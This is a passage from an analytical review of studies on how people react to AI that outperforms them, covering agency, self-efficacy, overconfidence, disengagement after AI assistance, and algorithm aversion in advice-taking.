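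The larger difference, in sense of agency, is harder to attribute to comparison. People tend to take credit for success and blame failure on something else, so losers may feel less responsible for the result whoever their opponent is. Working alongside a machine can also reduce the control people report. *Working with an online artificial partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) found this for a shared task, although an implicit measure of agency rose. This effect may have lowered both groups' ratings, but it can't explain the difference between winners and losers, because they all faced the same kind of opponent.

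### The indirect effect on anxiety

Losers were no more anxious about AI than winners, to a statistically detectable degree. The researchers nevertheless concluded that losing increases anxiety indirectly, by lowering agency and task-specific self-efficacy. They based this on a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into parts. With one mediator, for simplicity, it is

total effect = direct effect + (effect of losing on agency × link between agency and anxiety)

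The experiment supports the first term in the brackets, the effect of losing, because the researchers decided who lost. The second term, the link between feeling in control and anxiety about AI, is only a correlation among people with the same result, because the researchers did not decide who felt in control. Someone who worries a lot may report both little control and much anxiety about AI, even if neither causes the other. Anxiety about AI could also make a player feel less in control.

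An indirect effect can appear even when the groups barely differ. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each extra point of agency goes with 0.1 points less anxiety. Losers scored 0.94 points lower on agency, so the indirect effect would be about 0.09 points. The total difference in anxiety was 0.06, which would leave a direct effect of −0.03. An analysis can estimate the indirect effect precisely enough for it to be statistically significant, but if the link between agency and anxiety comes from a general tendency to worry, the indirect effect is not evidence of what losing does.

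A better test would vary agency directly, for example by letting half of the losing players choose their own puzzles and checking whether they were less anxious about AI than the other half. The experiment gives no good evidence that losing to an AI makes people afraid of AI, but it can't rule out a modest effect.

### Feeling inferior at work

At work, people mostly give AI part of a task and use what it produces, rather than play timed games against it. This can affect their confidence in ways that have nothing to do with being outperformed. In *If the Machine Is As Good As Me*, Kobiella, Flores López and colleagues (2024) followed 21 young professionals, aged 20 to 27, for two weeks while they researched and wrote an industry report for a course. Participants filled in a short diary each evening and gave an interview at the end. They used ChatGPT on 86 of the 182 days they recorded. On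 65% of those days they gave their productivity one of the top two ratings on a six-point scale, but they rated their sense of accomplishment that highly on only 35%.

Some participants felt inferior because they thought their ideas couldn't compete with ChatGPT's. One asked, "If the machine is as good as me, then what use am I?" This is close to the threat that Tesser's model predicts, but this participant was imagining being matched, not outperformed, and was questioning their usefulness rather than their ability. People can wonder why anyone would pay them to do their job even if they are as good at it as ever.

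Participants gave five reasons for a weaker sense of accomplishment, and feeling inferior to ChatGPT was only one of them. The others were that the work had become too easy, that it no longer felt like their own, that ChatGPT misunderstood their prompts, and that its output was poor. The first two of these come from handing work over, and someone who delegated to a junior colleague might feel the same without thinking the colleague was better. The last two are complaints that ChatGPT did the work badly. The participant who questioned their own usefulness also said that using ChatGPT for work sometimes felt like cheating, so one person's discomfort can have several causes.

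Others took pride in new things. One felt accomplished when a fourth attempt at a prompt produced exactly the right script, which the group then used unchanged. Another did not care who had come up with an idea as long as they had it. Participants complained that correcting ChatGPT's output took time, but they said in the interviews that this work gave them a sense of accomplishment because it made the result theirs.

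That source of pride depends on the AI's weaknesses. The participants used the free version of ChatGPT from August 2023, based on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current systems. When Kobiella and colleagues asked them how they would feel if ChatGPT gave them a perfect answer, they talked mainly about ownership, control and how much they had contributed. Better AI may therefore reduce people's sense of accomplishment by leaving them less to do, even if they never compare themselves with it.

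### Students who compare themselves with AI

*Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* measured comparison more directly. Wang, Liu and Huang surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China in April and May 2026. The researchers used three questions to measure how much the students compared their professional abilities with AI's and paid attention to the differences. They also measured anxiety about being replaced, motivation to learn about AI, and how valuable the students thought their field and training were.

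Students who compared themselves with AI more often were more anxious about being replaced (a correlation of 0.52) and almost equally more motivated to learn about AI (0.50). The researchers' statistical model relates comparison to perceived professional value through both of these responses. In standard deviations, its estimates imply

- through anxiety: 0.416 × −0.593 = −0.25
- through motivation to learn: 0.321 × 0.468 = +0.15
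- directly, through neither: +0.33

The sum is +0.23, so students who compared themselves with AI more tended to value their profession slightly more. The link between comparison and anxiety was stronger among students who saw AI as an obstacle to their professional development. In interviews with 20 other students, reactions to comparison also varied with the task and with what students counted as good work.

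None of this shows that comparison made anyone less confident. The comparison questions measure how often students compare themselves with AI, not whether they judge themselves to be worse. A student who checks her articles against ChatGPT's every day and always prefers her own would score highly. The value of journalism is also a separate matter from a student's ability at it. Students were surveyed only once, and ambitious students may compare, worry and study more without any of these causing the others. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people who more often compared their abilities with generative AI reported more threat to their identity but also higher self-esteem.

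*The Age of Human Comparison With AI* (2026) introduces a scale for anxiety about one's own competence relative to AI, which comes closer to the feeling of being outperformed. This anxiety is distinct from "AI self-efficacy", which is confidence in using AI. *How AI threat perception relates to post-adoptive AI agent engagement* describes an argument that a moderate threat can raise AI self-efficacy by prompting people to improve their skills. A journalist could become more confident at using AI while losing confidence in her own writing.

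### Evidence that using AI does not lower confidence

*It's better than me*, by researchers at Seoul International School and Ewha Womans University, reports a survey of 121 participants. Based on comparison theory, the researchers expected adults who used AI often to compare themselves unfavourably with it and so to have lower performance self-esteem, meaning self-esteem about their skills and competence. They found no significant correlation between AI use and performance self-esteem, and concluded that chatbots may not prompt the kind of comparison that people make with their peers.

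The result counts against a strong link between using AI and low performance self-esteem, but the survey could easily have missed a weak one. With 121 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant, and a survey of that size has a four-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.25. The participants were also chosen because they were easy to reach.

How often people use AI is also a poor measure of how much they compare themselves with it. Someone may use ChatGPT all day to tidy up emails and never think of it as a rival, while a novelist may read one good AI-written chapter and brood over it for weeks. People who find AI threatening may avoid it, which would make frequent users look more confident. People who already doubt their skills may use it more, which would make AI look harmful even if it were not. These tendencies could cancel out, so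 a near-zero correlation between use and confidence doesn't show that AI has no effect.

Kobiella and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT made people faster and improved their work but did not change their self-efficacy. *Artificial intelligence in higher education and graduate employability*, a review, describes a quasi-experiment with 200 science and engineering undergraduates in which AI help with writing was associated with higher self-efficacy, especially among weaker students. Quasi-experiments lack full random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, a system that writes better than a student can also help her write better than she did before, and that success may raise her confidence more than the comparison lowers it.

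Daily users of AI give similar accounts. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on diaries, interviews, and home and office visits with 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. Participants most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives. A woman in Singapore credited AI with her faster career growth, higher pay and the respect of male colleagues. A German flight attendant said it had helped her become a DJ.

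They described AI as something that extended their abilities, and few of their stories involve competing with it. This fits the earlier idea that people don't feel threatened by an AI they treat as a tool or count as part of themselves. But some of their confidence may have come from flattery, which an ordinary tool doesn't give. An early-career musician said her AI reminded her of her good qualities and told her that her dreams were worth pursuing. She thought this reassurance was why its effect on her felt so powerful.

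These gains do not contradict the lower sense of agency among people who lost the reasoning game. Beacock and colleagues use "agency" for a broad feeling of being able to take meaningful action in the world, as distinct from the feeling of controlling a particular outcome. Someone who loses a puzzle to an AI can still use AI to win an argument with her landlord.

The choice of participants also biases the study towards positive findings, because people whom AI had made miserable were unlikely to be using it every day. Several of the researchers work for Google, which makes AI chatbots. They do report that some participants noticed no gains, and they warn that people who feel more capable may not be more capable in the long run. Many participants shared that worry. One American was relieved to have help with data analysis, but he caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and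 told himself he was getting dumb. His confidence in his own mind had suffered, but he was comparing himself with what he used to be able to do, not with the AI.

### Too sure of work done with AI

People who work with AI can also be too confident. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Welsch and colleagues compared how well people did on logic problems with how well they thought they had done. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. In the first of two studies, 246 Americans worked through 20 problems from the US law school admission test, according to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. The second study, with 452 participants, replicated the findings.

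Without AI, the least skilled people usually overrate themselves and highly skilled people often underrate themselves, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared when people used AI, and overestimation was no longer mainly a problem of the least skilled. People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. This correlation doesn't show that learning about AI distorts self-assessment.

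One likely reason is that people judge how well they are doing partly by how hard the work feels. Struggling with a logic problem for ten minutes, for example, is a sign to someone that her answer may be wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) explains that quick, fluent answers from AI remove many of these signals, which encourages people to accept answers without checking them.

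People can overestimate the work they do with AI without overestimating their own skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, asked participants to predict their scores on a six-question final test. Those who had worked with AI predicted scores that were 0.53 questions too low on average, whereas an inflated view of their ability should have led them to predict scores that were too high. Those who had worked without AI underestimated themselves by more, at 0.93 questions.

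The researchers found no significant difference across five groups. One group had no AI, one had ordinary AI, and three had AI along with feedback or rewards meant to keep them thinking. But the means and standard deviations imply that comparing only the first two groups would give a p-value of about .04, before correcting for multiple comparisons. AI may therefore have slightly raised people's confidence in themselves, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That would be a much smaller problem than general overconfidence, and here it would have made their predictions more accurate.

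The analyst could therefore feel inferior to an AI and still be overconfident in the work she does with it. Suppose she expects to solve six out of ten forecasting problems alone and thinks the AI would solve nine. She accepts most of its answers and concludes that nine of their joint solutions are right, when only seven are. She makes this mistake despite her low opinion of herself because she judges the joint work mainly by her opinion of the AI. The more highly she rates the AI, the less capable she feels by comparison and the more she trusts their joint work. Because she doubts her own judgement, she also has less reason to overrule the AI when it is wrong.

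A young professional in Kobiella and colleagues' diary study described a similar split after delivering work that seemed high-quality but was really ChatGPT's. Nobody in that study checked whether the work was as good as the participant thought, and Fernandes and colleagues' main finding suggests it may not have been.

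## Do people give up sooner after working with AI, and is comparison the cause?

Comparison with AI could cause disengagement, meaning less effort, persistence or interest, because a person who doubts her ability has less reason to try. The insurance analyst may not try the next pair of forecasts because she expects to fail. Or she may protect her self-esteem by deciding that forecasting never mattered much, as Marta could with conference speaking. But she may also give up sooner because she is used to getting answers in seconds or is out of practice, and neither requires her to feel inferior.

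Direct competition is a good setting for studying the effect of comparison alone, because an opponent does none of the person's work.

### Competing against a machine

Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots* (2019), had 60 people compete with a robot arm at Cornell University. In each of ten two-minute rounds, the person and the robot counted the letter G in strings of 20 characters and put a block in the bin with the right number. The researchers varied the robot's speed at random, giving it final scores of about 5 to 45, and varied the prize from 10 cents to $3.80. The participant's chance of winning was 50% if the scores were tied, and rose or fell by one percentage point for each point she was ahead or behind. A robotic voice read out the current chance every five seconds, and she could stop at any time.

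People tried slightly less hard against a faster robot. As the robot's score rose from 5 to 45, people's scores fell by 1.72 points, or 8.4% of the average. They also liked the faster robot less, though they thought it was more competent.

After each round, participants rated how confident they were that they could do the counting task well. Their confidence fell by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale as the robot's score rose over the same range. They had also scored a little lower against fast robots, but adjusting for their own scores barely changed the result. The same people, doing the same task minutes apart, thought they were worse at it because the robot had been faster. This is good evidence that people use a machine's performance to judge their own ability.

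It doesn't follow that they slowed down because they felt less able. Kshirsagar and colleagues did not test that link, and they had designed the experiment around a different explanation, loss aversion. This is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Suppose *p* is the chance of winning, *v* the prize, and *λ* the number of times heavier a loss weighs than a gain. If people judge the result against what they expected, the lottery is worth

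value = *p·v* − (*λ* − 1)·*p*·(1 − *p*)·*v*

The part after the minus sign is the cost of likely disappointment, which is greatest when the odds are even. Scoring one more point raises *p* by 0.01, and so adds about

0.01·*v*·[1 − (*λ* − 1)(1 − 2*p*)]

A participant who scores 20 has a 65% chance of winning against a slow robot that scores 5 and a 25% chance against a fast one that scores 45. If *λ* is 2, an extra point is worth 1.3 cents per dollar of prize against the slow robot and 0.5 cents against the fast one. She therefore has less reason to hurry against the fast robot, even if her self-esteem is intact.

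On this account, larger prizes should make the discouragement worse. The researchers found no sign of that, and no statistically detectable effect of the prize on effort. They suggest that participants may have cared more about winning than about the money, perhaps because the voice kept announcing the odds. The formula would then still hold, with a fixed value of winning in place of *v*. But wanting to win for its own sake is similar to wanting to avoid looking worse than the robot, and the experiment can't separate the two because it did not measure self-esteem.

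Kshirsagar and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier experiment by the economists David Gill and Victoria Prowse, in which people competed against human opponents. Each extra point scored by a human opponent lowered a person's score by 0.045 points, compared with 0.043 for a robot opponent. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the human estimate was not statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that losing to a machine is especially discouraging.

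### Losing, and playing again

*When people are defeated by artificial intelligence in a competition task* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2021) directly compared losing to an AI with losing to a person, which the win-or-lose reasoning game did not. Participants took turns removing sticks of three colours. On each turn, a player could take any number of sticks of one colour, and whoever took the last stick lost. The researchers programmed the game so that participants always lost. Half believed they had lost to an AI and half to a person, although all of them played the same program.

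Participants then rated how much their own ability, effort, the opponent's ability and luck explained the result. These explanations matter because people who blame a failure on something lasting, such as ability, tend to expect to fail again, whereas people who blame a lack of effort may try harder next time. People often blame outside causes to protect their self-esteem, although this is less common in Japan than in Western countries. Yokoi and Nakayachi expected people who had lost to an AI to credit its ability more, blame luck less and be less willing to play it again.

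Three experiments tested 74 Japanese students, 788 other Japanese participants and 500 Americans. In all three, people blamed the two players' abilities more than effort or luck, whether they thought they had faced an AI or a human. Willingness to play again did not differ significantly by opponent among the students or the Americans, but in the experiment with 788 people, fewer wanted a rematch with the AI than with the human.

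The largest experiment had the best chance of detecting a small difference, so people may be slightly more reluctant to face an AI again. But participants could choose only whether to play the same opponent again. A person who declines a rematch with a program may reasonably assume that it will play just as well next time, while a human might make a mistake. That person might have given up only on beating the AI and still be glad to play the game with someone else.

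A superior machine can even make people work harder. Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* describes an experiment in which Nicolas Spatola and Alice Normand gave about 75 students a set of visual puzzles from an intelligence test. The students believed that an artificial agent was solving the same puzzles, but they were watching a recording of a pulsating blob in the corner of the screen. After 24 puzzles, the researchers told one group the agent was ahead, told another it was behind, and gave a third no scores. In the next round, students who thought they were losing solved no more puzzles than the others, but they were faster on the ones they got right.

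An intelligence test probably matters more to students than counting Gs, so Tesser's model predicts a greater threat here than in the robot competition. The model also allows for students responding by working harder, which is one way to close the gap. However, the improvement depended on students not feeling threatened by the agent or uncomfortable with it. Such Science also reports that those who felt threatened were more likely to think that these systems could improve, which would put the agent further ahead in the next round. The researchers did not control who felt threatened, and they measured self-esteem and attitudes only at the end. Some students may therefore have felt threatened because the second round had gone badly.

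People who did a task next to a better-performing robot, without interacting with it, reported lower self-esteem and self-efficacy and were less accurate than people whose robot did equally well or worse. Comparison can therefore affect performance, but it seems to make people try harder in some cases and do worse in others. None of these competitions led large numbers of people to give up.

### When the help is withdrawn

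At work, AI is more often a helper than an opponent, and people find out how much they rely on it when they have to work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 1,222 people recruited in the United States.

In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, starting with sums such as 3/5 + 1/4. One group had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the result. The other group worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues took skipping as a sign of giving up. The later experiments followed the same plan.

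| Experiment | People analysed | Share solved, after AI | Share solved, never had AI | Share skipped, after AI | Share skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect because of whom the researchers excluded. They left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve three without knowing how to do fractions. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. The exclusions therefore removed many of the weakest people from the group without AI but left such people in the group with AI.

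The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems beforehand. It also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the AI did, so that both groups lost something. The gap in problems solved shrank from 0.17 to 0.06, and the gap in skipping shrank to 0.03 and was no longer statistically significant. Both gaps were larger in the reading experiment, but that experiment was small, and its group without AI hardly skipped anything.

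The two later experiments combined show an effect on skipping of about 0.17 standard deviations, with a p-value of about .02, so people probably give up a little sooner after using AI. The doubling in the first experiment is an unreliable estimate of the effect's size. All three experiments tested people immediately after a single session of about 15 minutes.

Giving up explains only part of the fall in performance. People who had used AI skipped more problems, which count as unsolved, but they were also less accurate on the problems they attempted. In the second experiment, they got 79% of their attempts right, compared with 83% for people who had not used AI. In the reading experiment, the figures were 83% and 90%.

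Lack of practice is a likely reason people gave up sooner after using AI in the fraction experiments. The people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems themselves, and one of the three final problems repeated one of these exactly. Someone who had worked it out ten minutes earlier, or had got it wrong and studied the solution, had a clear advantage over someone who had pasted in an answer. Practice explains less of the reading result, because no final question was a repeat and five short exercises are unlikely to improve an adult's reading much.

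### Hints and answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used it, solved 89% and skipped 7%.

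Comparison doesn't easily explain this pattern. GPT-5 was just as good at fractions whether people asked it for a hint or an answer, so if its superiority discouraged people, it should have discouraged both groups. But people chose how to use it, and those who wanted to finish quickly may have both asked for answers and later skipped problems. The groups did equally well on the pretest, but it consisted of three easy sums, and someone willing to do those may not be willing to do 14 problems of rising difficulty.

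Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people persist less after working with AI. AI may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working unaided feels harder. It may also keep them from finding out what they can do. The study did not measure either of these effects, or confidence or threat.

Threat is unlikely to explain these results. Calculators have outperformed people at arithmetic for decades, and few adults pride themselves on fractions as the analyst does on forecasting, so Tesser's model predicts little threat. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, working with AI seemed, if anything, to make people slightly more confident about their solo scores. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what would happen when people care about the task.

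### Boredom after AI

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) used tasks closer to office work, such as writing a Facebook post, drafting an email and reviewing a subordinate's performance. They ran four studies with 3,562 participants and asked people how they felt. Some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while the rest did both alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

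*Research*, the researchers' own summary reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that when people moved from working with AI to working alone, their intrinsic motivation (the wish to do something for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by an average of 20%. People who worked alone throughout stayed much the same. Participants felt less in control while using AI, but their sense of control recovered when they went back to working alone.

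That recovery helps narrow down the cause. Wu and colleagues argue that people lose interest when they are not fully in charge of their work. Losing control could explain low motivation during the task with AI, but motivation was low in the solo task, when people were in charge again. They also suggest that AI takes over the most stimulating parts of a task. If so, getting those parts back should have made the work more interesting.

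A contrast between easy and hard work fits better. After ChatGPT has produced a decent performance review in seconds, writing an email from scratch may seem tedious, even though it would have seemed normal an hour earlier. This is close to the change in expectations that Liu and colleagues propose, but the two explanations differ because a task can be easy without being quick. Lost practice is an unlikely cause, since one writing task provides very little practice and the outcome measured was motivation, not skill.

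The studies can't rule out self-esteem threat as a cause. The researchers describe measuring control, motivation, boredom and the quality of the work, but not threat. Boredom could be a defence against feeling threatened. A manager who has just watched ChatGPT write a better review than hers might find it easier to call writing dull than to admit she is not very good at it. To test this, the researchers would have needed to ask people, between the two tasks, how they felt about their own ability.

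### Copying and collaborating

Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and colleagues (2026) did ask about ability. They also randomly assigned how each person would use AI, whereas Liu and colleagues let participants choose. beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness* reports that 269 people took part in a preregistered experiment and 270 in a follow-up survey. In the experiment, people did a writing task suited to their occupation. One group wrote it themselves, another copied and pasted AI-generated text, and a third wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

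According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, copying AI output lowered people's sense of ownership by nearly 20% compared with writing unaided. It also lowered their self-efficacy (confidence in doing the task without AI) by nearly 10%, and their sense that the work was meaningful by about the same amount. People who collaborated with AI gave ratings similar to those of unaided writers on all three measures. Among those who had copied, self-efficacy and sense of meaning were still lower after the second task, even though everyone had by then written something without help.

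In the first task, enjoyment and satisfaction with the result were up to 29% higher among people who copied the AI's text than among people who wrote unaided. In the second task, when the copiers no longer copied, their satisfaction was 21% lower than that of people who had written both pieces themselves. This drop was smaller for people who had collaborated with the AI.

Yin suggests that copying makes people reluctant to write for themselves again, and that seeing AI do the task well makes them feel unneeded. The second idea is close to a self-esteem threat. But the collaborators also saw what the AI could do, and they could compare themselves with it more easily because they had their own draft beside its improved version. If comparison alone were responsible, their self-efficacy should have fallen at least as much as the copiers'. The copiers differed mainly in having done almost nothing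 themselves, so they had no new evidence that they could do the task.

Comparison may still have contributed. The collaborators could count the polished text as partly their own, which may have made the AI less threatening. The copiers' disappointment with their second piece could also have come from comparing it with the AI's, though people can prefer the AI's text to their own without thinking less of themselves. The experiment measured self-efficacy, but not threat, self-esteem or whether anyone gave up.

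*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* also warns that a passive role in early creative work can lower satisfaction and quality, and that stronger writers may suffer more. Lost ownership would explain this, because strong writers have more to contribute and lose more when AI takes over. Tesser's model also predicts it, because strong writers are more likely to see writing as part of who they are. Researchers therefore can't tell from skill alone which explanation is right.

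### Losing interest in work that AI does badly

People may disengage even when they think the AI is worse. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants rated three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. The researchers told half of them that a marketing professional had written the slogans and half that AI software had, then invited everyone to suggest their own slogan.

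About 26% did so. The share was 3.4 percentage points lower among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label. The AI-label group also found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations, yet they rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive. Nobody had handed over any work, lost any practice or got used to quick answers. An upward comparison should have discouraged people more when they thought a professional had written the slogans, but they were more discouraged when they thought AI had.

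The result also conflicts with Reich and Teeny's finding that an AI label made people more willing to write a story of their own. Their participants had first judged whether they could have done better, which may have encouraged them to try because they thought the AI was a weak writer. Participants in the slogan experiment considered how meaningful the task was, which may have made them doubt that something a company had left to software was worth their effort. If so, the same label can raise or lower effort depending on what people are thinking about when they see it.

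People may also try less when working with a machine because they don't feel guilty about keeping it waiting, which has nothing to do with ability. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019) had people do their part of a shared task alongside either other people or robots. Those with robots did less, although the pay was the same. The study examined social incentives, such as concern for a teammate and pressure not to let her down.

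### An experiment that would separate the explanations

*Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, a study plan in a public registry of social science trials, would have people design a book cover with either another participant or ChatGPT and then measure their intrinsic motivation. This would show whether an AI partner is more discouraging than a human one. But the partners would differ in social pressure as well as ability, and both would take over some of the work.

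A better experiment would test the parts of the experience separately. Everyone would finish by working alone on the same difficult problems, and only what they did beforehand would differ. For each group, the table shows which explanations predict more skipping than among people who work alone throughout.

| Before the final problems, participants... | Self-esteem threat | Expecting instant answers | Lost practice | Lost ownership | Contrast with easy work |
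|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| solve practice problems alone, then learn that an AI got them all right | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| do the same, but submit the AI's answers in place of their own | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| get answers instantly from the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| get the AI's answers after a one-minute wait | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| get answers instantly from an answer key | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
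| solve practice problems alone, then some very easy ones | No | No | No | No | Yes |

If people skip more after only being told that an AI did better, comparison is enough to make them disengage. If they skip as much after using an answer key as after using an AI, comparison adds little, because an answer key is unlikely to make people feel inferior. A one-minute wait should help if people skip because they have come to expect instant answers. If delayed answers still do harm after the researchers account for threat, ownership and easy work, that would point to lost practice. This reasoning assumes that the effects of these causes add together, which they may not.

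The researchers should measure momentary self-esteem and task-specific self-efficacy just before the final problems, so that performance on those problems can't affect the ratings. They should also pay for correct answers. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments lost nothing by skipping problems, so some may have skipped because they just wanted to get paid and leave, not because they were discouraged.

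Most importantly, the participants should care about the task. A study could recruit accountants to solve accounting problems and ask them beforehand how much being good at accounting matters to them. A threat to self-esteem should mainly affect those who care most, while a habit of expecting quick answers should affect people whether they care or not.

Such an experiment would be expensive because it would need about 2,800 people, with 400 in each of the six groups in the table and 400 more working alone. Groups of that size are needed to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups four times out of five. Even then, the experiment would measure only whether people skip a few problems in one afternoon, not whether they give up a game or a profession.

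## Do people reject correct AI advice to protect their self-esteem?

People who keep working on a task with a more capable AI can still protect their self-esteem by ignoring its answers. Suppose the insurance analyst has just finished a forecast when the AI system suggests a more accurate figure. Accepting it would mean conceding that the system did better at something she prides herself on. She can avoid that by deciding the figure is wrong, but she then keeps the worse forecast. In Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model, dismissing the AI's answer is one way of making the performance gap look smaller than it is.

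People reject good advice for many reasons, even when nothing about the adviser threatens them. An experiment that only shows people ignoring correct AI advice therefore doesn't show that self-esteem is the cause.

### How researchers measure advice-taking

In a typical experiment, a participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. If the answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate

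weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the analyst first estimates losses of 100, the AI advises 140, and she settles on 110, her estimate has moved 10 of the 40 units towards the advice, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

The best weight for advice depends on how accurate the adviser is. If the analyst and her adviser are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, she should average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8, which cuts her average squared error to 20% of what it would be without advice. A weight of 0.3 cuts it only to 51%. So someone who gives a more accurate AI the same weight as any other colleague loses much of the benefit.

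An average weight of 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that one person in four adopted it and the rest ignored it. The weight becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate, so *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes cases where the two differ by less than five units. In its forecasting experiment, people gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert.

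For yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often people override the AI. Suppose that a person working alone would get 70 of 100 questions right and the AI would get 85. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 5, so they disagree on 35. The AI is right on 25 of these and the person on 10. If she always follows the AI, she gets 85 right. If she overrides it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets on average

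60 + ½ × 25 + ½ × 10 = 77.5

She loses half of the AI's 15-point advantage. Overriding the AI can also help, and someone who always knew when to do it would get 95. But when she and the AI disagree, the AI is right 2.5 times as often as it is wrong, so to beat it she would have to override its wrong answers at more than 2.5 times the rate she overrides its correct ones.

People in real experiments can fall well short of that kind of judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two in three overrides were mistakes. If the study's four groups were of similar size, the AI was right about 75% of the time, and participants overrode about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice. They had some ability to tell correct advice from wrong,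 but they would have done better by accepting all of it.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to act as admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done on their course. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results. Others saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results, did both, or skipped the practice. All participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The researchers ran five studies with this design, with 2,367 participants in total. Two of the studies used a task about ranking American states instead.

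The model forecast better than people in every study. But participants who had seen it perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion and proposed that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Protecting self-esteem does not seem to explain why people bet on themselves after watching a model outperform them. Participants who had seen only the model's forecasts also avoided it, though it had not yet beaten them. In one study, seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it even though the human alternative was an anonymous earlier participant, and betting on a stranger does nothing for one's own self-esteem.

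Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference, for algorithmic over human advice, when people had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds and were told it came from either an algorithm or earlier participants. The true weight was 164 pounds. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from people. The algorithm had averaged other people's guesses, so both descriptions were true. People showed the same preference when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Other researchers who were asked to predict the attraction result expected people to rely less on the algorithm than on human advice.

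The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who skipped the practice stage chose the model more often than the human. Those studies showed only how people respond after seeing an algorithm err, though later writers often cite them as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

People appreciated the algorithm less in two situations that bear on self-esteem. Appreciation was weaker when they chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own than when they chose between the algorithm's and another person's. It was also weaker among national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. These professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

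Tesser's model predicts this, because forecasting presumably matters more to a professional forecaster's self-image than to a lay person's. But professionals also have more reason to trust their own forecasts, and may simply overestimate how good they are. Comparing them with lay people therefore can't show whether they reject advice out of pride or because they honestly misjudge their ability.

### Why people reject advice that doesn't threaten them

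People discount advice from almost everyone. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only 30–35% of the way towards another person's estimate, although averaging the two would have made them more accurate. So moving only 35% of the way towards an AI's estimate doesn't show that someone feels threatened by it. Asbach (2024), in *Do I want to work with this AI?*, gave people an algorithm's demand forecasts for ten products. These were the best forecasts possible, but without a persuasive message, people used them only 51% as much as they should have.

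Overconfidence can also lead people to reject correct AI advice. A person who wrongly believes that she gets 90 questions in 100 right will override an AI that gets 85 right, however secure she feels. Showing people their true scores should help separate this from self-esteem threat, because an overconfident person then has less reason to resist the AI, while a threatened person may resist it more.

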